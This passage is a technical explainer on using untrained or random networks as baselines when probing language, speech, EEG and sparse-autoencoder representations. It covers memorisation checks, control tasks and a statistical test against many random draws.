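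Recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time and carry information forward from each position to the next. A much simplified layer of this kind computes the vector at position t as

h_t = A e_t + B e_(t−1),

where e_t is the embedding of the current word, e_(t−1) is the embedding of the previous word, and A and B are matrices of random numbers.

Suppose a probe has to decide whether "run" is a noun or a verb. In one random draw with two dimensions, A turns the embedding of "run" into (−0.26, 0.69). B turns "the" into (0.42, −0.23) and "will" into (−0.18, 0.35). The vector for "run" is therefore

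- (0.16, 0.46) after "the", where it is a noun
- (−0.44, 1.04) after "will", where it is a verb.

A static embedding would give "run" the same vector in both places. The random layer gives it a different vector after each word, so a probe trained on the two examples can learn that a positive first number means "noun". The layer has learned nothing about nouns or verbs, and the probe learns which vector to call a noun from its training labels.

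The probe may fail when the neighbour is new. If B turns "might" into (0.50, 0.13), the vector for "run" after "might" is (0.24, 0.82), and the probe wrongly predicts a noun. With trained embeddings, "might" would probably lie close to "will". B could then turn it into (−0.10, 0.39), which would put "run" at (−0.36, 1.08), and the probe would correctly predict a verb. Random layers on top of trained embeddings can therefore support some generalisation that a fully random network cannot.

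Two dimensions are too few to keep many words apart, but real networks have hundreds. In 500 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, so they are almost at right angles. The contributions of a word and its neighbour therefore overlap little, and a probe can pick out either one.

Random projections also roughly preserve the distances between vectors. According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a suitably scaled random projection can keep all distances among n points within a factor of 1 ± ε, using a number of dimensions proportional to log(n)/ε², however many dimensions the points had originally. Such a projection therefore keeps similar words close together and dissimilar words far apart.

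In the simplified layer, a linear probe can only add up separate evidence from each word. Real layers also apply a nonlinear function, which lets the probe respond to particular combinations of words. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) draws on Thomas Cover's 1965 result that classes are more likely to be linearly separable after a nonlinear mapping into many dimensions, provided the points do not fill the space too densely.

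Random layers make some of the information in a sentence accessible to a probe, but they add none. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that any encoder that gives different inputs different vectors, including a random one, preserves all the information in those inputs.

Engineers deliberately use the same arrangement in reservoir computing, where they feed a signal into a fixed random network, the reservoir, and train only a simple classifier on its states. In an echo state network, the recurrent version, the state must depend on past input, with the influence of older input gradually fading. Engineers can usually ensure this by keeping the largest absolute eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix below 1. For example, if each step halves what the network carries forward, a word four positions back contributes a sixteenth of its original strength. Zhang and Bowman note that such networks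 have worked for speech recognition, language modeling and forecasting. A probe on an untrained recurrent network is essentially the same device, so a high score is expected and is not evidence that the probe is faulty.

### Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM

Zhang and Bowman wanted to know which training task teaches a network the most syntax. They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next word, translate English into German, predict an adjacent sentence or reproduce their input. Their baseline was an untrained LSTM with random embeddings, whose weights they drew uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1.

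They probed these networks on newspaper text for two kinds of tag. The first was part of speech, with 45 tags. The second came from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), in which a tag specifies how a word combines with the phrases around it. The tag for "run" in "run the office" marks it as a verb that needs a noun phrase on its right and another on its left. There are 1,327 CCG tags, and choosing the right one depends much more on the rest of the sentence. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

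Zhang and Bowman also repeated the probing with 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences. The table gives percentage accuracy for word lookup, the first layer of the untrained network, and the better layer of a bidirectional language model trained on 1 million sentences.

| Task | Probe's training data | Word lookup | Untrained network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
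| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 95.5 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 93.8 |
| CCG | All | 71.6 | 85.4 | 92.5 |
| CCG | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 89.4 |
| CCG | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 82.8 |

With all of the probe's training data, the untrained network closes 58% of the accuracy gap between word lookup and the language model on parts of speech, and 66% on CCG. With a tenth of the data, it closes 28% and 41%. With 1%, it scores below word lookup on both tasks. Between the full data and 1%, the untrained network's accuracy on parts of speech drops by 19.2 points, while the language model's drops by only 2.6. Comparing them only with all the data would therefore greatly underestimate the effect of training the network.

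The language model and the untrained network differ slightly in architecture, because Zhang and Bowman trained the model's left-to-right and right-to-left halves separately. A translation encoder is a closer match to the untrained network. The best one trained on 1 million sentence pairs reached 95.7% on parts of speech and 91.4% on CCG, so the gap between trained and untrained networks remains small with a matched design.

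Giving both networks access to the same words matters more. A language model that processed text only from left to right scored 84.9% on CCG even after training on 63 million sentences, slightly below the untrained network's 85.4%. The untrained network processed text in both directions, so its vectors could reflect the words that followed. The left-to-right model's lower CCG score is due more to its lack of access to those words than to what it learned. It still scored higher than the untrained network on parts of speech, at 95.4%.

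The baseline also affects claims about layers. Earlier work on translation models found that the first layer predicts parts of speech better than the second. The untrained network showed the same pattern, with 93.7% accuracy for the first layer and 90.5% for the second. Zhang and Bowman concluded that this pattern may come from the design of stacked LSTMs rather than from the training task.

### Evidence that the probe memorises neighbouring words

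Zhang and Bowman propose that the untrained network scores well because the probe learns to identify a word's neighbours from its vector and memorises which arrangements of words go with which tag. Many of the arrangements in the test set also appear in the training data when there are many labelled sentences, but most do not when there are few.

The scores for the untrained embeddings fit this account. With all the training data, a probe for parts of speech reached 90.2% on the random embeddings alone and 93.7% on the first layer, which mixes in the neighbouring words. With 1% of the data, the embeddings scored higher, at 79.1% compared with 74.5% for the first layer. Mixing in the neighbours seems to make the word itself harder to recognise, so it helps only when the probe has enough examples to use the neighbours.

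Zhang and Bowman tested whether the neighbours are recoverable by training another probe to predict the word a fixed number of positions away from a given vector. The possible answers were about 1,000 words that each occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in the text. The probe was more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one. The untrained network's first layer was better for adjacent words, and its second layer tended to be better for more distant ones.

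Trained language models and translation encoders do better at tagging than random networks and need far fewer labelled examples, even though their vectors reveal neighbouring words less well. This is evidence against the idea that their tagging scores come from memorised neighbours, because then the network that best reveals the neighbours should also be the best at tagging. Training seems to make grammatical categories easier to read from the vectors, and the exact identity of nearby words somewhat harder.

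The evidence that the tagging probe memorises is less direct. Zhang and Bowman used separate probes for tags and for neighbouring words, so they showed that the information needed to memorise was available, but not that the tagging probe relied on it. A more direct test would score the tagging probe separately on word arrangements that did and did not occur in its training data.

It is also unclear whether the probe memorises whole phrases or simple rules, such as that a word after "the" is probably a noun or an adjective. Such a rule also works for phrases the probe has never seen. The neighbour test cannot settle this, because its upper limit of 1,000 occurrences excludes very common words such as "the", which are often the best clues to a tag. The probe also had a large hidden layer, so a linear probe might have extracted less from the random vectors.

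### ELMo with random orthonormal weights

Using their orthonormal version of ELMo, Tenney and colleagues found that learned weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's gain over the lexical layer. The gain averaged 9.1 F1 points, so at least 6.4 points came from the learned weights and fewer than 3 from the random mixing.

By comparison, the convolution whose window included only one word on each side closed 72% of the gap. The random encoder's output also contained some information about those words, but it closed less than 30% of the gap because it combined that information arbitrarily, leaving the probe to separate it.

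The random encoder also did best on grammatical relations between nearby words, and its score fell quickly as the distance grew. One would expect this from a reservoir in which older input fades. Full ELMo's score fell much less, so the learned weights matter most for distant words.

Zhang and Bowman's untrained network covered a much larger share of the gain, 58% and 66%, but the two studies' results are hard to compare because they used different tasks, probes and lower references. The lower reference was word lookup in one study and ELMo's trained lexical layer in the other.

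### Random encoders for whole sentences

Wieting and Kiela tested three random networks that turn the trained word embeddings of a sentence into a single vector. The simplest multiplies each 300-dimensional embedding by a random matrix with 4,096 rows and pools the results. The other two are a random LSTM and an echo state network. They compared these with InferSent, an LSTM trained on labelled sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, and SkipThought, which was trained for about a month to predict neighbouring sentences in books.

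The table shows probing accuracy on five tasks, in per cent.

| Task | Pooled embeddings | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 87.5 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 83.7 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Main phrases of the sentence, in order | 62.7 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
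| Whether two adjacent words have been swapped | 50.0 | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Whether two clauses have been swapped | 53.8 | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

The random LSTM is the closest match to InferSent in architecture. On these tasks, InferSent scores between 0.6 points below it and 2.7 points above it. Random encoders do best when the answer depends on which words occur. The random projection beats both trained encoders at identifying a word in the sentence, and SkipThought does worst. As in Zhang and Bowman's result for neighbouring words, training can make exact word identity harder to recover.

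Like the averaged embeddings in Klubička and Kelleher's test, the random projection does no better than chance on swapped words. The two random recurrent networks do somewhat better because their states depend on the order of the input. The echo state network even beats InferSent on this task by 5.6 points. A trained encoder still has the highest score on each of the four tasks other than word identity.

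Some of these differences have little to do with training. Pooled embeddings have 300 dimensions and the random projection has 4,096, which gives the probe more weights to fit. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random projection of the same size. Pooling also matters. If the encoder averages the projected word vectors, a linear probe should gain nothing in principle, because the result is the same as projecting the average word vector. A real gain requires a nonlinear step, such as taking the maximum in each dimension.

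The echo state network also had more settings to tune, which Wieting and Kiela think is probably why it beat the other random encoders on practical tasks such as classifying reviews. Across ten of these tasks, the best random encoder scored an average of 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought, though SkipThought may have been at a disadvantage because it used older word embeddings. Wieting and Kiela concluded that much of the strength of sentence encoders comes from their word embeddings. Conneau and colleagues had already found that untrained LSTMs did well as sentence encoders, and later work on the same tasks confirmed this.

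### Speech models and the effect of architecture

Random networks differ in what information they preserve. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) probed three speech models for phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. The models were a recurrent network and a transformer, both trained to transcribe speech, and a second recurrent network trained to match spoken captions with images.

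One of their probes identified the phoneme at a given moment from the vector for that moment. In the random recurrent networks, this probe did considerably better in the higher layers. For the model trained on images, the random version scored close to the trained one in every layer. In the random transformer, scores did not rise with depth, and training made a large difference.

Chrupała and colleagues attribute this contrast to the way each architecture mixes its input. A recurrent layer combines the current moment with the one before it, so even random weights give the probe some useful local context. A transformer layer combines all moments of the recording at once, and random weights don't favour the nearby ones, so adding layers doesn't help the probe. Chrupała and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the models also differed in their input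 features and speech data.

Chrupała and colleagues' second probe pooled the vectors over a whole utterance and predicted which phonemes occurred in it. The trained recurrent networks scored clearly higher than the random ones from the early recurrent layers onward. Pooling brought the random activations close to zero, which left little information for the probe to use. With only the first probe, they would have concluded that training had a weak effect on how recurrent networks encode speech sounds. The same random network can therefore be a strong baseline for single vectors and a weak one for pooled vectors.

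### Random transformers

Most current language models are transformers, and the mechanism from the simplified recurrent layer does not carry over to them directly. When the weights that control attention are small and random, each word attends almost equally to all the words it can attend to. Its vector then contains its own embedding plus a rough average of the others. A probe may be able to tell which words occur in the sentence, but the vector contains less information about which one is next to the current word.

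Experiments on transformers suggest that much of a random network's score comes from word identity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* probed BERT and fully random versions of it for parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers were reliably better than the random versions. The paper's explanation is that much of the information is already available from the token embeddings and survives the random layers. The probes used 500 sentences. With labelled data that scarce, Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM did worse than every trained network. Random transformers may therefore preserve word identity in a form that is easier to learn from than untrained LSTMs do, although the two studies used different probes and text.

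Random transformer layers can also lower a score. In a second experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* probed Pythia-160m for the coordinates of places, keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the blocks above them. R² was about 0.45 for the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the random blocks. The trained blocks scored slightly higher than the random ones. The embeddings were therefore a higher baseline than the random network for this model, and a researcher who reported only the random network would have credited the trained blocks with some of what the embeddings already supplied.

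*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports scores for larger and more recent models. It measures how well small groups of coordinates detect token features, without training a probe. The scores are AUCs, so chance is 0.5.

| Model | Random weights | Trained weights | Random network's share of the lead over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 36% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 39% |
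| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 52% |

The paper attributes the random networks' above-chance performance to the random projections preserving similarities between input embeddings. But few individual features were detectable. Of the 175, none reached an AUC of 0.75 in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 did in the random Mistral. These figures come from a single random draw per model.

Heap and colleagues give more direct evidence that high scores depend on stable word identity. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A language model described each feature, and a score measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, trained and random Pythia models received similar scores. But when they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token,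 the scores fell to near chance.

Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The similar scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues did not measure probe accuracy, but it could also fail to reflect such differences on any task that a probe can largely solve from word identity.

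These transformer experiments show that word identity survives random transformer layers. None of them repeats Zhang and Bowman's test of predicting the neighbouring words, so they don't show whether a word's neighbours can be predicted better from a random transformer than from a trained one.

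## Testing a trained network against many random ones

The score of a random-network baseline depends on which random weights the researcher draws. If a trained network scores two points above one random network, it might score zero or four points above another. Drawing many random networks gives a range of scores to compare with the trained network's score.

### How much random networks vary

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured this variation in networks that process EEG, the electrical activity of the brain recorded from the scalp. They probed six pretrained models (five public and one of their own) and paired each with an untrained network of the same architecture. The probe was a logistic regression on a layer's averaged vectors, and they chose which layer to report using separate validation data.

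Across 18 combinations of model and task, two random draws of the untrained network had scores that differed by 0.030 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference was 0.115, for the model LaBraM in detecting Alzheimer's disease, where one draw had an AUC of 0.857 and the other 0.741.

With a difference that large, a researcher who tested only one untrained network could have reported either a gain or a loss from pretraining. Other figures in the paper imply that the pretrained LaBraM scored about 0.808 on this task, 0.067 above one untrained network and 0.049 below the other. The test data consisted of 159 five-second recordings from only four people, so scores on this task are probably less stable than most.

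If the scores of random networks are roughly normally distributed, an average difference of 0.030 between two of them corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.027. A trained network's lead of 0.02 over a single random network would then mean very little. Averaging many random networks makes the baseline more precise, but a lead of 0.02 over that average is still weak evidence, because about 23% of random networks would beat the average by at least that much.

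Jeon and colleagues also compared pretrained and untrained networks on sleep staging, in which the probe assigns each recording to one of five stages. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over three seeds, where chance is 0.2. The differences come from unrounded scores.

| Model | Pretrained | Untrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.596 | 0.461 | +0.135 |
| LaBraM | 0.527 | 0.479 | +0.048 |
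| In-house model | 0.366 | 0.360 | +0.006 |
| LUNA | 0.568 | 0.593 | −0.024 |
| EEGPT | 0.552 | 0.584 | −0.033 |
| LuMamba | 0.565 | 0.601 | −0.035 |

The untrained network scored higher for three of the six models. These differences are about as large as the typical difference between two draws, so they are better evidence of no visible benefit from pretraining than of harm. Variation between draws is far too small to explain CBraMod's gain.

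A probe on signal strength in five frequency bands scored at most 0.520, and five of the six pretrained models beat it. Three of the five were LUNA, EEGPT and LuMamba, whose untrained versions beat it by more than the pretrained ones did. Comparing the pretrained versions only with this simpler baseline would have made their lead look like a benefit of pretraining.

The untrained networks also matched or beat the pretrained ones for three of six models on emotion recognition, two of five on imagined movement and one of six on detecting a brain response called the P300. Unlike in Zhang and Bowman's tagging experiments, reducing the labelled data to a tenth did not bring out a consistent advantage for pretraining. The gap between pretrained and untrained scores grew by more than 0.02 in 5 of 18 cases, and the pretrained network scored higher in only two of those.

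The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the pretrained models, because several received recordings that differed from their pretraining data in length, channel layout or scaling. Jeon and colleagues also describe the study as exploratory, because they added the sleep and emotion tasks after seeing their first results.

### The test, step by step

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper gives a similar example in which a probe on a fully random BERT predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from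 film reviews better than chance.

The test has five steps.

1. Decide which weights to randomise and how, since this determines the claim under test.
2. Draw B random networks.
3. Run the same labelled sentences through the trained network and all the random ones, and train and score the same kind of probe on each.
4. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. Call this number K.
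5. Compute p = (1 + K) / (B + 1).

Under the null hypothesis, the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the random networks' scores, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 100 random networks, its chance of ranking in the top five of 101 is at most 5/101. A small p therefore means that a random network would rarely score so high.

This also explains the two 1s in the formula, which count the trained network among the draws. Without them, a trained network that beat all the random ones would get p = 0, which no finite number of draws can justify.

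For B = 100, the formula gives these values:

| Random networks that match or beat the trained one | p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/101 = 0.0099 |
| 1 | 2/101 = 0.0198 |
| 4 | 5/101 = 0.0495 |
| 5 | 6/101 = 0.0594 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the trained network passes if no more than four of the 100 random networks match or beat its score. The test is valid for any number of random networks, B, but a small B limits how low p can go. With 20 random networks the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network passes only if it beats all of them. With 10 the minimum is 1/11, or 0.091, so it cannot pass.

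The test takes fairly little compute because the random networks need no training. Each one requires only a single pass of the labelled sentences through the network and a new probe for every layer.

The p-value accounts only for the variation between random networks on one set of sentences. It does not show whether the result would hold for other sentences, or for a second network trained the same way from different initial weights.

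The same formula works with other kinds of random comparison, but the meaning of p changes. Jeon and colleagues retrained their frequency-band probe on shuffled emotion labels 500 times for each split of the data. No shuffled version scored as high as the probe trained on the real labels, so p was 1/501, or about 0.002. This result shows that the probe beats chance, but it cannot show an effect of pretraining because the baseline uses no network.

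### Correcting for the number of layers

Researchers usually probe every layer, and each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose none of a network's 12 layers truly differs from the corresponding layers of random networks. If the 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A network's layers resemble one another, so the real figure is probably lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

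The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 12 layers, each one has to reach 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so the test needs

1/(B + 1) ≤ 0.05/12, which gives B + 1 ≥ 240 and B ≥ 239.

With 239 draws, a layer passes only if the trained network scores higher than every random one. No layer can pass with 100 draws, because the smallest possible p-value, 0.0099, is above the corrected threshold.

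The researcher can instead run a single test on the best layer, which takes less compute. This means taking the highest score across the layers of the trained network, doing the same for each random network, and applying the formula once to these maximum scores. Twenty random networks are then enough to reach a p-value of 0.05. A significant result supports only the claim that the trained network's best layer scores higher than the best layers of random networks.

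Comparing a trained network with random ones works only if the researcher chooses the best layer in the same way for every network, because the choice itself raises the score. Jeon and colleagues compared choosing the layer by its test score with choosing it on validation data. Using the test score raised the reported result by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an earlier layer chosen by test score beat the output layer, while the layer chosen on validation data scored worse than the output layer. Choosing the random networks' layers in the same way gives them a similar advantage.

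### Three experiments with 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. All the probes are linear and are scored by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and uses each in turn to test a probe trained on the other nine.

| | Sentiment | Parts of speech | Coordinates of places |
|---|---|---|---|
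| Network | BERT-base | BERT-base | Pythia-160m |
| Data | 1,000 film-review sentences | 500 news sentences | A dataset of place names |
| Input to the probe | Average vector of the sentence | Vector of each token | Average vector of the name |
| Random weights | All | All | Transformer blocks only |
| Layers that beat the random networks | None | Middle layers | Final layers |

On sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random BERTs, though the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

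The trained BERT's part-of-speech accuracy was highest in its middle layers, and only those layers passed the test. They beat the random networks by much less than they beat the majority class. The paper describes no correction for the number of layers, and with 100 draws none of BERT's 12 layers could have passed a Bonferroni correction. The pattern across layers is therefore more informative than the exact list of layers that passed.

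For the coordinates of places, the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45 and the random blocks about 0.38. The trained network's final layers scored far above the random blocks, with a Z-score of about 25. A Z-score is the distance from the random networks' average, in standard deviations of their scores. With 100 draws, p cannot go below 0.0099 however large this distance is, so the Z-score is useful for showing its size.

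The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. A Z-score relative to the random blocks cannot establish this, because the embeddings are the higher baseline. The trained layers' R² would have to exceed the embeddings' 0.45, not just the random blocks' 0.38.

### Reading a result that is not significant

The first experiment could have missed a real difference between the trained and random networks, partly because it averaged the vectors of each sentence, so it doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Words such as "awful" reveal much of a review's sentiment, and random networks preserve information about which words occur, so a probe on averaged vectors can use those words whether or not the network is trained. Training might help with phrases such as "not awful", but this effect may be hard to detect in an average over the whole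 sentence.

The sample was also small. The probe trained on 900 sentences in each round, and a BERT-base vector has 768 dimensions, so the probe had almost as many weights as training examples. Even a stable probe with 80% accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.3 points on 1,000 test sentences.

Drawing more random networks would not solve this problem. If the trained network scores higher than 90% of all possible random networks, p settles near 0.10 however many the researcher draws. Using more sentences can help because it makes every score less noisy, so a real difference is easier to see.

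A failed test also doesn't mean that the layer lacks the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against this reading of the part-of-speech results. Both networks can score well by using information from the token embeddings. The paper treats the trained network's increment over the random ones as the quantity of interest:

increment = trained network's score − average score of the random networks.

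The increment and the p-value can rank two layers differently, as in this made-up example:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.860 | 0.815 |
| Average of 100 random networks | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Standard deviation of the random networks | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| Random networks that match or beat the trained one | 2 | 0 |
| Increment | 0.060 | 0.015 |
| p | 0.030 | 0.0099 |

Training improved Layer B's score by only a quarter as much, but Layer B has the smaller p because the random networks' scores hardly vary at that layer. A Z-score can be large for the same reason, so it doesn't measure the size of the improvement either.

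It is therefore best to report the increment first, with the spread of the random scores and the p-value. Researchers can estimate the increment's margin of error by resampling the test sentences many times and recomputing the increment each time. This requires no further passes through the networks, because they can reuse the stored vectors.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

The test can be used with any score, but it can detect the effect of training only if training changes that score. Training often made little difference to the description scores that Heap and colleagues computed for sparse autoencoder features.

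They scored 100 features per autoencoder, on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model received a feature's description and examples with certain tokens marked, then judged whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The score was the AUC of these judgements. Random networks scored lower than trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and the results overlapped in the largest.

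The trained and random models differed in how closely their features were tied to single tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is low when the feature responds to only one or two. In the random models, descriptions of the features generally became less accurate as entropy increased. The trained models also had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

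A formal test on entropy might therefore detect a difference that the description score misses, but these experiments have too few repetitions for such a test. Heap and colleagues repeated the measurements with five random seeds only for the smallest model, and even with five separate random networks, p could not fall below 1/6.

In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the findings, several commenters accepted the results but attributed them largely to the scoring method. Features that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe, and random networks have many of them. Heap and colleagues' examples from random versions of Pythia-6.9B include features for the tokens "papers", "small" and "tasks", which fits this explanation.

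One commenter also recalled that the AI company Anthropic had tried a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token features, along with others its researchers could not make sense of. The commenter still considered the new paper a valid contribution because it tested many more layers and added controls. The entropy results support the commenters' explanation. Heap and colleagues do not dispute that autoencoders can find more in trained networks than in random ones, but they argue that the average description score may not show it.

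Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One baseline fixed the direction that represents each feature at a random value, and another did the same for the weights that determine when each feature is active. A third let the directions change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

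| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vectors' variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from individual features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Every baseline used vectors from the trained Gemma model, so these results concern the autoencoder, not what Gemma learned. They suggest that a high score on these measures is weak evidence that an autoencoder's features are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues found further support for this in artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they reconstructed about 71% of the variance.

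The third baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its own length. That is large for a space with 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, where two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. This is the baseline that matched the fully trained autoencoder on feature descriptions, so part of its success may come from what it learned.

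## Finding out why a baseline comes close to the trained model

Sometimes a probe scores as high on a baseline as on the trained network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict parts of speech from the second layer of ELMo, and it tagged 97.0% of the words correctly. The same kind of probe reached 97.1% on an untrained LSTM that read ELMo's word embeddings. The near tie has several possible explanations, only one of which is that ELMo's second layer has learned nothing about parts of speech.

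| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorises a label for each word | Control task, or separate scores for seen and unseen words | The probe also learns arbitrary labels, and the baseline does much worse on unseen words |
| Word identity nearly settles the task | Word lookup or static embeddings | A probe without any context scores almost as high |
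| Test items repeat training items | Remove the repeated items from the test set | The gap widens on the items that remain |
| Accuracy is close to its limit | Count errors, or measure description length | The baseline makes many more errors, though the gap in points is small |
| Training added little | All of the above, and many random networks | The gap stays small in every check |

Memorisation, informative words and repeated items often occur together, because a probe can benefit from memorising a word only if the word reappears in the test set and usually keeps its label. However, they need different remedies. A smaller probe helps against memorisation, but if word identity is enough to solve the task, only a different task will separate the trained model from the baseline. No single check can establish that training added little, and that conclusion is reasonable only once the other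 explanations have failed.

### Less training data for the probe

The check that takes the least work is to retrain both probes on smaller and smaller parts of the labelled data, for example by halving it repeatedly, and to plot both learning curves. Both probes should be trained on the same subsets, with several random subsets of each size because scores from small subsets are noisy.

If the baseline catches up only when the probe has a lot of training data, as Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM did, the probe is learning something from the examples that the trained network makes easier to find. If the baseline and the trained model have similar accuracy at every training set size, the amount of data does not explain why they are close.

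### Testing the probe on words it has not seen

Memorised labels are useless for new words, so testing a probe on words absent from its training data can show whether it relies on memorisation. This is easy with static embeddings, because the vocabulary can be split into one half for training and one for testing. It is harder with contextual representations, because the network needs whole sentences and any two sets of sentences share many words.

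In 2018 Arianna Bisazza and Clara Tump trained a probe only on the vectors of words from one half of the vocabulary and tested it only on words from the other half. They had noticed that a probe could predict even a random feature with high accuracy when the same words occurred in training and testing. A weakness of their split is that the sentences stay whole, so the vector of a training word may contain information about the test words around it.

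Comparing a probe's accuracy on test words that did and did not occur in training is an unfair way to measure memorisation, because the new words are mostly rare. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) avoids this by splitting the sentences at random into two halves and training the probe on only one. Words that occur only in the training half count as seen, and those only in the other half as unseen. Because the split is random, the two groups should be equally rare and equally difficult. The probe then tags a separate test set, and the difference in accuracy between seen and unseen words measures memorisation.

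The paper applied this to a translation model from Czech to English. These are the accuracies of a linear probe for parts of speech, on the model's static word embeddings and on the output of its encoder:

| Training sentences | Seen words: embeddings | Seen words: encoder output | Unseen words: embeddings | Unseen words: encoder output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.5 | 90.5 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.0 | 94.7 | 82.8 | 93.9 |
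| 30,000 | 93.5 | 95.8 | 88.0 | 95.9 |

With 50 training sentences, the embeddings score 8 points higher than the encoder on seen words and 13 points lower on unseen words. Averaging over both groups would hide most of this difference. With 30,000 sentences, the encoder leads by only 2.3 points on seen words but by 7.9 on unseen words. At that size, the linear probe on the encoder's output no longer shows measurable memorisation, while a probe with a hidden layer of 512 units still scores 1.6 points higher on seen words than on unseen ones.

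Common words are missing from this comparison. If a word occurs in k training sentences, the probability that all of them fall into one particular half is about (1/2)^k, which is 0.1% for ten sentences. The method therefore tests rarer words. The paper argues that these are the interesting ones, because a network can treat a very frequent word as a special case, but it calls the shortage of moderately common nouns and verbs a flaw.

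### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measure memorisation by giving the probe a task that it can solve only by memorising. Their control task for parts of speech takes four steps.

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, with the same probabilities as the tags have in the real data.
3. Replace the real tag of every word with the drawn one, in the training and test data alike and regardless of the sentence.
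4. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with the new tags, and score it on the test data.

If "the" is randomly assigned the tag for plural nouns, every "the" in the corpus is labelled a plural noun. The grammar of "the" doesn't predict this tag, so the probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorise the tag. It can do no better than chance on words that were not in its training data. If 97% of the test words occurred in the training data, the highest possible score is 97% plus any correct guesses on the remaining 3%.

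Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe on ELMo's first layer it is

97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0,

and for a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units it is

97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5.

The larger probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the arbitrary ones. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the larger one has more than a million, which is plenty to memorize a tag for each word. The larger probe's small advantage on the real tags may therefore come from its extra capacity rather than from information in ELMo's vectors that a linear probe misses.

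Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the probes more selective:

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

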